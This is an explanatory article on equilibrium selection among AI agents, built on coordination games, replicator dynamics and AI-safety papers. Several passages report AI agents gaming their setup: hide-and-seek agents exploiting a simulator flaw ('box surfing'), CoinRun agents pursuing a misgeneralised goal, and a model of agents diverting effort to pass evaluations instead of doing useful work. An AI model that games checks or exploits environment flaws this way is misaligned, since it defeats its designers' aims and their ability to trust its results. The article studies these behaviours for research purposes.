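# Unanticipated equilibrium selection as an explanation for surprising multi-agent behaviour

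## Three explanations for a strategy nobody expected

Unanticipated equilibrium selection is one explanation for surprising behaviour in a population of AI agents. An agent is a program that observes its situation and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, and a population is two or more agents that act on one another. When a population does something its designers did not foresee, they usually suspect that they gave the agents the wrong objective or never tested the situation in which the behaviour appeared. If neither is true, the explanation may be equilibrium selection, meaning that several stable patterns of behaviour were possible under the same objective and conditions, and the history of learning led the agents into one that nobody had in mind. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

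### A game with two stable outcomes

Suppose a company runs many software agents that exchange data in pairs. Each agent of a pair chooses protocol A or protocol B without seeing the other's choice. If both use A, the exchange produces 10 units of value for the company. If both use B, it produces 6. If the choices differ, neither agent can read the other and the exchange produces nothing. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Each agent's reward is exactly the value that its pair produced:

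| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent uses B** | 0 | 6 |

A strategy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation; here it is a choice between A and B. A best response is the strategy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. The best response to a partner using A is also A, which earns 10 instead of 0, and the best response to a partner using B is B, which earns 6 instead of 0. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. A population in which every agent uses A is therefore an equilibrium. So is one in which every agent uses B, because an agent that tries A alone meets only partners who cannot read it, and its reward drops from 6 to 0.

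The reward is not at fault in the all-B population, because it ranks outcomes as the company does, with a shared A above a shared B and a shared B above a mismatch. The company loses 4 units on every exchange, and the agents forgo the same 4 because their interests coincide completely with the company's.

In this game, any reward that keeps the company's own ranking of outcomes leaves all-B as an equilibrium. To rule it out, the designers would have to make A the better choice against a partner on B, which means rewarding a failed exchange more than a working exchange over B. That might be a sensible way to move the population, but it ranks a worthless outcome above a useful one.

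### What each explanation claims

An engineer now inspects the population and finds every agent on B.

The company may have misspecified the reward, so that it ranks outcomes differently from how the designers would. Suppose the company rewards agents for the number of messages they complete, and a pair on B completes twelve short messages in the time that a pair on A completes eight long ones of greater value. All-B then scores highest, and more capable learners would only find it more reliably. The engineer can check for this by computing the reward for both outcomes and seeing whether it ranks them as the company would.

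The surprise may instead be a coverage failure, caused by a condition that occurs in deployment but was absent from the tests. Suppose the engineers tested the agents over a fast line, where the agents used A. In the field the line drops long messages, so the agents use B, as they had learned to do on poor lines. One test over a poor line would have revealed this before release.

Equilibrium selection is the process by which a population ends in one equilibrium when several exist. In this explanation, the reward is the value itself and the line is the one the engineers tested. The agents are on B because enough of them happened to use B early in learning to make it rewarding, and the rest adapted to them. With different chance events early in learning, the same program under the same reward would have ended on A. Game theorists call this path dependence, meaning that the final outcome depends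 on the starting point and the history as well as on rewards and conditions. The starting points from which learning leads to all-B form that outcome's basin of attraction. Neither of the usual repairs helps, because the reward is already right and further tests over the same line would show agents exchanging data smoothly, at 6 units a time.

The distinction between the three explanations depends on what "correct objective" and "adequate testing" mean. "Correct" has to mean that the reward ranks every joint outcome as the designers would, including outcomes they never thought of. If it meant that the reward guarantees the best outcome, all-B would prove the reward incorrect, and equilibrium selection would be misspecification by definition. "Adequate" has to mean that the tests cover the external conditions of deployment, such as tasks, inputs, line quality and the number of partners, and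 that the agents do well under those conditions. If the conditions to test also included the other agents' strategies, a population on B would be an untested condition, and every surprise would be a coverage failure.

Some evaluators would resist that narrower usage, with some justification, because the partners' behaviour is a large part of what an agent faces. The narrower usage is still practical because engineers can list line speeds before training starts but cannot list the partners' strategies in the same way, since training produces them.

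Equilibrium selection can explain the strategy only if at least two stable outcomes exist under the same rewards and conditions, and a different history could have led to another of them. The engineer must show this even after finding no fault in the reward or the tests. Otherwise, any behaviour the engineer failed to explain could be called "selection".

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Another explanation, goal misgeneralisation, can be mistaken for equilibrium selection because the reward is not at fault in either case. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that learn a goal other than the one their reward expresses. In situations unlike its training, such an agent keeps its skills but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue some other reward that happened to coincide with the real one in training. The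 term comes from Rohin Shah and colleagues, who published their own paper on the subject in 2022.

Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it and went competently to the end, because it had learned to move right. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another experiment the agent learned to collect keys, which are useful only for opening chests, and at test time it kept collecting keys it did not need.

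More variety in training does not always prevent goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two ways of choosing training environments. Domain randomisation, which varies the environments at random and optimises average reward, still produced misgeneralised goals in small grid worlds. Methods that concentrate on the environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward were more robust, though they did not always reach the policies they are designed to find.

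In the protocol game, the fault could arise if the menu listed protocol A first throughout training and the agents learned to pick the first item, earning 10 every time. If a software update then reversed the list, the whole population would move to B. Each agent's choice of B would be a best response to everyone else's, so a snapshot of the population would look just like the result of equilibrium selection. Reversing the menu again would expose the difference, because the agents would follow the position on the list and not the protocol. A test with a reordered menu would have caught the fault, so by the definitions above it is a coverage failure with a particular cause inside the agent.

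The distinction matters when choosing a fix. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts goal misgeneralisation with incompetence in new circumstances. It points out that fixing incompetence can worsen the effects of a wrong goal, because an agent that predicts its surroundings better also plans better towards that goal.

Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's chance events. A population with two stable outcomes should, over enough seeds, end sometimes on A and sometimes on B. Consistent behaviour is only weak evidence against selection, though, because selection will also give the same result run after run if nearly all starting points lead to B.

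### Hide-and-seek

Agents in a group can also surprise their designers without a second equilibrium. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Agents received a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area and no reward for touching objects.

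At first the agents ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games after that, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. The researchers thought this was the end. Quanta Magazine reported that they had predicted the chasing, hiding and forts, but not what came next. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. OpenAI wrote that its team had not known the environment supported some of the agents' strategies. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

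"Box surfing" arose because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it stood on the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it carried the box along. That rule was the same in every run, and Baker and colleagues plot three independent runs that pass through the same six stages. Three runs are few, but they give no evidence that a different history would have led to a different outcome. When the environment was less varied, fewer stages appeared and the hiders sometimes learned to carry boxes as shields instead, but that variation came from a change in the training conditions.

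Whether the reward was misspecified depends on what the designers wanted. The paper counts surfing among the ways in which agents exploited small inaccuracies of the environment, and calls for methods of building environments without such unwanted behaviour. On that view the reward was incomplete, because a win by surfing scored as well as any other. If the designers wanted whatever strategies the game allowed, they got what they wanted and only failed to foresee it. Coverage failure doesn't explain surfing on either reading, because the behaviour appeared in the training environment itself.

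Baker and colleagues could trace the trick to a single rule because they had built the world and could watch training from the start. Observers of larger systems often cannot trace behaviour this way. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI placed roughly 1,200 agents in isolated computing environments and gave each a cybersecurity task. The agents behaved unexpectedly. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) cautions that the observations do not establish how the agents acquired this behaviour, so they are not enough on their own to assign the case to any of the three explanations.

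### How a surprise can follow good tests

Equilibrium selection can also become visible during training, if the first population the engineers train settles on B. A population that passes adequate tests and surprises its designers afterwards is harder to understand.

If agents keep learning after release, a population that used A throughout the tests can shift towards B when a large group of new agents joins whose first choices lean towards B, because the older agents adapt to the newcomers. The company may also test one population, find that it uses A, approve the design, and later train a replacement with the same code and reward but a new seed. If the replacement settles on B, the test results are still accurate for the first population but don't describe the replacement.

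Third, the surprise can come from interaction with other developers' agents. Suppose one company's agents have settled on strategy A and a rival's on B. Each company tests its own agents against one another and finds that every exchange works. When the two populations meet, every mixed pair gets a payoff of 0, which is worse than either company saw in any test. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object that developers build and test their systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact.

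Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) formalise this difficulty in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. An evaluation consists of a distribution of test situations and a rule for scoring behaviour in them. It is static if the distribution is the same for every policy (strategy) the engineers evaluate. In deployment, people, organisations and other algorithms respond to the policy, and their responses change the situations it meets. Making the test situations more varied does not fix this unless the variation reflects those responses. A dynamic evaluation would include counterparts that adapt to the system under test, and would have to specify which kind of equilibrium it aims to measure. Trivedi and colleagues concede that no existing method meets all their requirements.

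In the protocol game, a test against partners fixed on A can therefore show that an agent uses A well, but not whether its partners will still be using A next month.

### How the idea entered AI safety

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019), first circulated in 2018, extends the study of badly chosen metrics from single agents to groups. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could do well harms its own results because of what other agents do, whether or not any of them is malicious. One of his five types is coordination failure, in which agents clash even though their goals are compatible. In one of his models, several agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and then spend their remaining money on using it. They overspend on bidding even if they all have the same reward function.

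Manheim also remarks that a bad equilibrium can be stable, and hard to leave even for agents that share their goals, which is very close to the all-B population. But he attributes all five types to agents whose models of the world do not fully account for the behaviour of others. That diagnosis does not fit the all-B population, where each agent always correctly expects its partner to use B and responds in the best way available.

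Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made the choice among equilibria central to his analysis. In the game he analyses, the players are the developers and their moves are the learning agents they release. He assumes that each agent's reward perfectly captures what its developer values, to separate problems of coordination from problems of alignment. The remaining problem is that the game has many equilibria. Two teams may each train agents until they behave fairly and efficiently among themselves, but the two populations may still do arbitrarily badly when they meet, because each plays its part in a different equilibrium. Clifton therefore proposes that developers agree in advance on compatible agents or on a procedure for choosing among equilibria.

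Clifton also helped organise the report by Hammond and colleagues, who describe Manheim's paper as the work most similar to their own but find that his framework does not capture every risk. They sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, conflict is failure among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation where the designers wanted competition. They list equilibrium selection as a direction for research on conflict. In the protocol game, a mixed pair is a clear case of miscoordination. The all-B population fits the scheme less well, because its agents coordinate successfully but on the less valuable protocol.

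Trivedi and colleagues, in their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gave the danger a name, "equilibrium selection risk", and describe it as landing in a bad equilibrium "rather than failing to find one". Their formal definition starts from a set of equilibria and a function W that assigns each a level of social welfare, for instance the sum of what all participants receive or the amount that goes to the worst-off. Suppose that releasing a policy π moves the system from the basin of equilibrium E₁ to the basin of equilibrium E₂. The equilibrium selection risk of π is then

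ESR(π) = W(E₁) − W(E₂),

which is positive when the release makes things worse. If a new kind of agent tips a population from all-A to all-B, and W is the value produced per exchange, the figure is 10 − 6 = 4. The definition measures the loss once a shift occurs and leaves out how probable the shift is, so it is a narrower quantity than "risk" suggests. Nor does it cover a population that learned B from the outset, since that population never left a better equilibrium.

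The paper distinguishes this risk from misalignment, the pursuit of goals that people do not share. It argues that a perfectly aligned system can still tip a society into a worse equilibrium because of how others respond to its presence, even if none of its individual actions is misaligned. The protocol game supports the logical point, but the paper's practical examples are less clear. It describes recommendation algorithms that succeed at maximising engagement but increase polarisation as aligned with their specification. That is a weaker standard than alignment with the designers' real aims, and an engagement score that ignores polarisation could reasonably be called a misspecified reward. The paper's opening example, an imagined evening in 2027 when restaurant-booking agents flood the market with phantom reservations, is also unclear. It would be a case of equilibrium selection only if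 the same rewards allowed a stable pattern without phantom bookings.

A wrong reward and equilibrium selection can also occur together. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model in which AI agents put some weight on a proxy, passing evaluations, and may divert capacity away from useful work. When few agents divert, useful work pays well enough that an agent does not act on its flawed objective. When many divert, common losses become likely, useful software earns less, and the same proxy reward can justify diversion. The model can therefore have three equilibria for the same weight on the proxy, with low, middling and high diversion. At the middle one, a small rise in expected diversion would lead agents to divert still more, but the feedback is too weak for that at the other two. The flawed reward makes the harm possible, and selection among the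 equilibria determines how much of it occurs. If the weight on the proxy is small enough, zero diversion is the only equilibrium, so repairing the reward can also settle which equilibrium is selected in this model, although no such repair is available in the protocol game.

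## Why correct objectives can leave several stable outcomes

The protocol game has two equilibria because each agent does best by copying its partner. In games of this kind, the equilibria may all be equally good, one may be better for everybody, or each may suit a different agent. A game that has only one equilibrium when played once can also have many when the same agents play it repeatedly.

### Equally good conventions

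*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives a minimal case. Two agents each send one of two symbols, and both score 1 if the symbols match.

| | Partner sends 0 | Partner sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent sends 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent sends 1** | 0 | 1 |

"Always send 0" and "always send 1" are both equilibria, and both earn the maximum. Each is a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, and each agent keeps to it because the others do. Suppose one training run ends on 0 and another on 1. The agents in each run earn a perfect score together, but an agent from one run earns nothing when paired with an agent from the other. The designers could favour one symbol in the reward, but only by inventing a preference.

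*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation in teams of large language models. One agent may work as if the team were dividing the task into parts, while another works as if they were debating whole answers and merging them. Either method is reasonable if every agent follows it, but a mixture is incoherent. According to the paper, a small change to the prompts or to the random sampling of text can lead the same team to behave completely differently as a group.

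### Equilibria of unequal value

In the protocol game one equilibrium is worth 10 and the other 6. More actions can add more inferior equilibria, as in the penalty game, which Garrido-Merchán takes from work by Claus and Boutilier in 1998. Both agents receive the number in the cell that they jointly choose:

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays X** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
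| **Agent plays Y** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent plays Z** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Every matching pair of actions is an equilibrium. For example, if both agents choose Z and only one switches, its payoff drops from 4 to 0. A central controller choosing both actions would pick X for both, but neither agent can move them both to X by itself.

With a shared reward, the best joint outcome is always an equilibrium, because no agent can improve on it by changing what it does. Other equilibria can be far worse. If a shared B in the protocol game were worth 0.01 instead of 6, all-B would still be an equilibrium.

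John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, distinguished two reasons for favouring one equilibrium over another. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent a higher payoff than the alternative. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. In the protocol game, all-A is payoff-dominant. It is also risk-dominant, because A earns 5 on average against such a partner and B earns 3.

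The two criteria can disagree. Suppose the engineers give B a fallback, so that an agent on B can fetch its data from an archive if its partner cannot read it. Each agent's reward is now the value that the agent itself delivers, and B pays 6 whatever the partner does:

| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent uses B** | 6 | 6 |

All-A and all-B are still equilibria, and all-A is still payoff-dominant. But against a partner equally likely to use either protocol, an agent earns 5 on average from A and 6 from B, so all-B is now risk-dominant. If the partner uses A with probability p, an agent earns 10p from A, which is the better choice only when p exceeds 0.6, up from 0.375 in the original game. The fallback improves B and so makes A less attractive by comparison to an agent that does not know what its partner will do.

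This disagreement depends on separate rewards. If both agents received the pair's total, each would get 20 when both chose A, 12 when both chose B and 6 for a mismatch. Against a partner equally likely to choose either action, A would then average 13 and B would average 9. In any symmetric two-action game with a shared reward, a mismatch adds the same amount to both actions' averages, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant.

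With three actions, a shared reward no longer gives this protection. In the penalty game, an agent whose partner chooses at random expects −3.33 from X, −4.67 from Y and 1.33 from Z. Its best choice is therefore Z, the cautious action, which belongs to the worst of the three equilibria.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game for language models with the same tension. Each of two agents has a case containing a hidden unsafe option that only the other agent can uncover. An agent can stay with a local question, worth 0.35, or pay 0.10 to inspect the other's case and post a warning. Making the right final choice in its own case earns an agent 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly. If agents always answer the local question correctly, heed warnings and go wrong without them, the payoffs are:

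| | Partner inspects | Partner stays local |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent inspects** | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| **Agent stays local** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Mutual inspection is payoff-dominant, with a payoff of 0.55 compared with 0.35 for mutual local work. But mutual local work is risk-dominant by a wide margin, because inspecting is the better choice only if the partner inspects more than 90% of the time.

### Equilibria that favour different parties

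Two companies may agree that their agents should use the same protocol and disagree about which. In each cell below, the first number is the first company's payoff and the second number is the second company's:

| | Second company's agent uses A | Second company's agent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First company's agent uses A** | 10, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First company's agent uses B** | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria, and neither is payoff-dominant, since the first company prefers A and the second prefers B. Even if each agent's reward is exactly what its owner wants, the two owners still have a bargaining problem, and appealing to fairness does not settle it. If the companies want the largest total, their agents should always use A, which gives them 10 and 3. Taking turns gives them averages of 7 and 4. Equal payoffs require using A in one exchange out of eight and B in the rest,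 which gives each company an average of 4.75.

All three patterns are equilibria of the repeated exchange if both agents follow the same schedule, because each agent then matches the other's choice in every round. Clifton's warning about separately trained populations applies here, since an agent that takes turns will do badly when paired with one that equalises payoffs.

### Repeated play

Repetition can create equilibria that the single game does not have. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses, an agent receives:

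| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other agent does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Now suppose the agents play indefinitely and remember earlier rounds. Each agent values a reward one round away at γ times the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in every round is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ) in total.

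Suppose both agents play grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. If neither defects, each earns 3 in every round. An agent that defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore a best response when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so the condition is γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.67. At γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5.

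Permanent defection by both agents is an equilibrium at every discount factor, because an agent that cooperates with a permanent defector gets 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing later. When γ is at least 0.5, the same rewards therefore support both lasting cooperation and lasting defection.

Tit-for-tat, the strategy of repeating the partner's last move, requires more patient agents because it punishes for only one round at a time. An agent facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 in turn. At γ = 0.6 this is worth about 7.81, more than the 7.5 from steady cooperation. Tit-for-tat is a best response to itself only when γ is at least 2/3.

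The folk theorem generalises the example. Game theorists knew the basic result in the 1950s, before it was published, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a widely used version in 1986. If the agents are patient enough and can see one another's past moves, the repeated game has an equilibrium for any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives every agent more than the others could hold it down to. The result also requires a technical condition on how much the agents' payoffs can vary independently, and matching the payoffs exactly requires a shared source of randomness.

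In this prisoner's dilemma, an agent can always secure a payoff of 1 by defecting. Sufficiently patient agents can therefore settle on 3 each, but also on lopsided payoffs of 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other. Garrido-Merchán concludes that we learn almost nothing from being told that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game.

An agent that cannot condition on the past can sustain only mutual defection, while a single bit of memory is enough for grim trigger. He therefore warns that two laboratories training agents on the same dilemma may report opposite results because one gave its agents memory or set a higher discount factor. That difference would come from which equilibria were available to the agents rather than which one they selected.

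### When only one equilibrium exists

Equilibrium selection can explain an outcome only if the game has more than one equilibrium. The simplest case where it doesn't is when each agent has a dominant strategy, one that earns it more than any alternative whatever the others do. Manea's MIT lecture slides, *Game Theory* (2016), use the single-round prisoner's dilemma to show that two dominant strategies can leave both players worse off than they could have been. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) gives an example in which two suspects serve two years in total if both stay silent and six if both confess, yet each does better by confessing. It compares this with a coordination game that has the same two actions, where it is an equilibrium for both to confess and also for both to stay silent.

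A game can have a single equilibrium even when only one player has a dominant strategy. Manea alters a prisoner's dilemma so that the first player gets 2 instead of 0 for cooperating with a defector. The second player still does better by defecting, whatever the first player does. The first player then does better by cooperating, which gives 2, than by defecting, which gives 1. The only equilibrium is for the first player to cooperate and the second to defect.

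In a social dilemma, each participant does better by acting selfishly, but all would be better off if none did. When agents meet only once and selfish action is dominant, the bad outcome is the only equilibrium, and designers can predict it from the payoffs before training. They may still fail to predict it, but another run with a different seed would produce the same outcome.

Many supposed selection failures may be conflicts of incentive like this one. Trivedi and colleagues describe their imagined booking agents as a collective-action problem, in which agents acting in their own interest degrade their shared environment. If a phantom booking benefits an agent whatever its rivals do, the empty restaurants follow from the incentives. If the agents meet every evening and can respond to one another's past conduct, restraint may also be an equilibrium, and selection is again a possible explanation.

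A small change in payoffs can turn an equilibrium selection problem into a prisoner's dilemma. In Malenfant's game, raising the cost of inspection from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers the payoff for mutual inspection to 0.45. An agent that leaves the inspecting to its partner still gets 0.50, and mutual local work still gives each agent 0.35, so local work is now the dominant strategy. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the inspection cost reaches 0.15, but mutual inspection remains better than mutual local work until the cost reaches 0.30.

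The language models did not follow this calculation closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, inspected in about 70% of cases at a cost of 0.30, twice the cost at which mutual inspection stops being an equilibrium. Its behaviour changed nearer the cost at which the two joint outcomes are worth the same. In a separate experiment with scripted partners, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inspected in 46.3% of decisions where inspecting lowered its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. A payoff table identifies the equilibria for agents that maximise those payoffs, but a language model told to maximise them may do something else.

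An equilibrium can also be unique in games without dominant strategies. Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) gives a condition for this in games where players choose amounts from a continuous range. *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (2016) restates the condition using each player's payoff gradient, the rate at which its payoff would rise if it increased its own amount. Roughly, whenever the players move from one combination of choices to another, the changes in their gradients must, on balance, oppose the move. If that holds and the range of choices is bounded, exactly one equilibrium exists. Rosen also showed that players who keep adjusting their amounts along suitably weighted gradients converge to it from any starting point.

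Suppose two agents send x₁ and x₂ units of data over a shared line, each between 0 and 12, and the value of each unit falls as traffic grows. Agent 1's payoff is x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂), so its gradient is 12 − 2x₁ − x₂, and agent 2's gradient is 12 − 2x₂ − x₁. Each agent's gradient falls twice as fast with its own traffic as with its partner's, so Rosen's condition holds. The only equilibrium is 4 units each, which gives each agent a payoff of 16. Both would get 18 if they sent 3 units each, so a unique equilibrium can still be worse for both agents than another outcome. The protocol game fails the condition because the payoff from A rises as a partner uses A more, which reinforces a move towards A instead of opposing it.

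Designers can sometimes ensure a single equilibrium by changing what agents maximise. Xie and colleagues add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are, and prove that the equilibrium is unique when the bonus is strong enough relative to agents' influence on one another. They concede that this condition can be too conservative for large language models and treat it mainly as a design principle. Their methods improved on comparable baselines by 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points on average across reasoning and planning tasks. These gains are consistent with their diagnosis but do not establish it, because the methods may have helped for reasons other than the choice among conventions.

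Such a bonus can eliminate a poor equilibrium without improving payoffs much. In the protocol game, with a weight of 5 on the entropy (in natural logarithms), the only equilibrium has each agent using A about 79% of the time. The agents often fail to match, so the average exchange is worth about 6.5, barely more than the 6 in the all-B population that the bonus eliminated.

Some equilibria are also too fragile to count as a second stable outcome. Garrido-Merchán gives a shared-reward game in which one action earns 1 only if the agent's partner makes no mistakes, while another earns 1 regardless. Each action is part of an equilibrium, but if the partner errs 1% of the time, the first action earns only 0.99 on average, and an agent that explores during training will drift away from it. The all-B equilibrium in the original protocol game is much more stable, since an agent would gain by leaving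 B only if its partner used A more than 37.5% of the time.

### Does a bad equilibrium make the reward misspecified?

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic but object that designers want good results, so a reward that permits a bad equilibrium is the wrong reward. On this view, equilibrium selection is just misspecification at the group level.

The objection is weak when agents share a reward that already ranks every joint outcome correctly. The original protocol game has such a reward, and only a reward that ranked outcomes incorrectly could eliminate all-B as a stable outcome. An engineer who hears that the reward is "misspecified" will look for a ranking error that doesn't exist.

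The objective itself can be wrong when agents have mixed motives, meaning that their interests only partly overlap. Suppose one company owns both of Malenfant's inspectors and inspection costs 0.20. Rewarding each agent for its own payoff creates a prisoner's dilemma that the company does not want. The company can instead give both agents the average of their two payoffs, which is 0.45 if both inspect, 0.15 if only one does and 0.35 if neither does. Mutual inspection is then an equilibrium. The individual rewards were misspecified for the company's purposes because they left out the loss that each agent's choice imposed on the other.

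Under the averaged reward, however, an agent that starts inspecting alone still lowers its reward from 0.35 to 0.15, so mutual local work is also an equilibrium. Correcting the reward has replaced a conflict of incentives with a problem of equilibrium selection. The protocol game with the fallback is open to the same criticism if one company owns both agents, because an agent on B ignores the loss to a partner on A. Sharing the total reward would correct that and make all-A risk-dominant, but all-B would remain an equilibrium.

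If the agents belong to different owners, each reward may be correct for the owner who wrote it, and nobody has the authority to write a reward for the whole group. The objection then applies to whoever sets the rules for how the agents interact, such as a platform or a regulator.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works backwards from desired outcomes to rules. Its strictest standard, full implementation, requires every equilibrium under the rules to be acceptable, not just one. Trivedi and colleagues take a related position, citing Maskin and Roger Myerson, two founders of the field. They ask not only what people want, but also which arrangements can last once every party has adapted to the others, and which processes select the good ones.

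By that standard the company is responsible for the all-B population even though its reward is correct, because it also decided what each agent can see and when it moves. It could have removed the main support for all-B without changing the reward, by having one agent in each pair choose first and letting the other see the choice. The second agent would do best by copying, so the first would do best by choosing A. All-B would then remain an equilibrium only if the second agent would answer A with B, and it would lose 10 units by doing so if the first agent ever chose A.

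This is a good argument about responsibility, but the two diagnoses still differ, because fixing a misspecified reward requires changing how it ranks outcomes, while fixing the protocol game required changing the order of moves. Full implementation also misses some failures. The symbol game meets that standard because both of its conventions are acceptable, but agents from two separate runs can still score 0 together.

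## How starting points and learning rules decide the outcome

Whether a population playing the protocol game ends up using A or B depends on how many agents start with each protocol and on the rule they use to adjust. For a simple rule, we can calculate the exact dividing line between the two outcomes.

### The dividing line in the protocol game

Let x be the share of a large population that uses protocol A, and let agents meet at random. An agent on A then earns 10x on average, and an agent on B earns 6(1 − x). The replicator equation, a standard model from evolutionary game theory, assumes that a strategy's share grows in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the population's average. It suits agents that copy more successful ones. For the protocol game it gives

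dx/dt = x(1 − x)(10x − 6(1 − x)) = x(1 − x)(16x − 6).

As long as both protocols are in use, x(1 − x) is positive, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of 16x − 6, which is zero at x = 0.375. Above that share, A spreads until everyone uses it, and below it, A dies out. The basin of attraction of all-A therefore runs from 0.375 to 1, and that of all-B from 0 to 0.375. A population at exactly 0.375 would stay there, but any disturbance would send it towards all-A or all-B.

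Consider two populations of 100 agents, one with 37 agents on A and the other with 38. In each round, multiply each protocol's share by its payoff and divide by the population's average payoff. With 37 agents on A, A earns 3.70 and B earns 3.78, so A loses ground. With 38, A earns 3.80 and B earns 3.72, so A gains. The percentages on A then develop as follows:

| Round | Starting from 37 | Starting from 38 |
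|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 35.5 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 29.9 | 45.8 |
| 6 | 13.2 | 70.1 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 99.3 |

The gap between the populations widens because each agent that changes protocol makes the same change more attractive to the rest. The populations still look similar after two rounds but have almost nothing in common after eight.

The probability that a population ends in a basin depends on how starting points are distributed as well as on the basin's size. If every starting share were equally likely, 62.5% of populations would reach all-A. But if each agent makes its first choice by tossing a coin, a population of 100 starts with fewer than 38 agents on A only about 0.6% of the time, so it almost always reaches all-A. Smaller populations are more likely to start with too few agents on A. A population of 20 starts with fewer than 8 on A about 13% of the time.

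In the version with the archive fallback, B always yields 6, so the equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(10x − 6) and the threshold is 0.6. The same 100 coin-tossing agents reach all-A less than 2% of the time. The fallback changed the likely result from all-A to all-B without changing the payoff of either.

Reinforcement learners do not copy one another, but their average cooperation was still close to what the replicator equation predicts in most of the two-action games simulated in *Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). The simulated populations had 10,000 agents that used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. One of the games was the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only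 together but either can gather safe food alone, much like the protocol game with the fallback. The final level of cooperation in the stag hunt depended on the agents' initial estimates and choices, as the equation implies.

### Two learners on opposite sides of the line

The same thresholds apply to a single pair of agents that learn what to expect of each other. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes a model in which each agent holds a belief about how likely its partner is to take the cooperative action, and best responds to it. If both agents in the original protocol game start with beliefs above 0.375, each sees the other use A, and their beliefs rise further. If both start below, they settle on B. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

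A simple rule of this kind is fictitious play, in which an agent counts its partner's past choices and treats their frequencies as probabilities. Suppose agent 1 starts as if it had seen A in 5 of 10 exchanges, and agent 2 as if it had seen A in 3 of 10. Agent 1 uses A and agent 2 uses B, so each agent's choice moves the other's belief towards the threshold. After two exchanges, agent 2 has counted A in 5 of 12 cases, or 42%, and switches to A. Both agents keep using A from then on.

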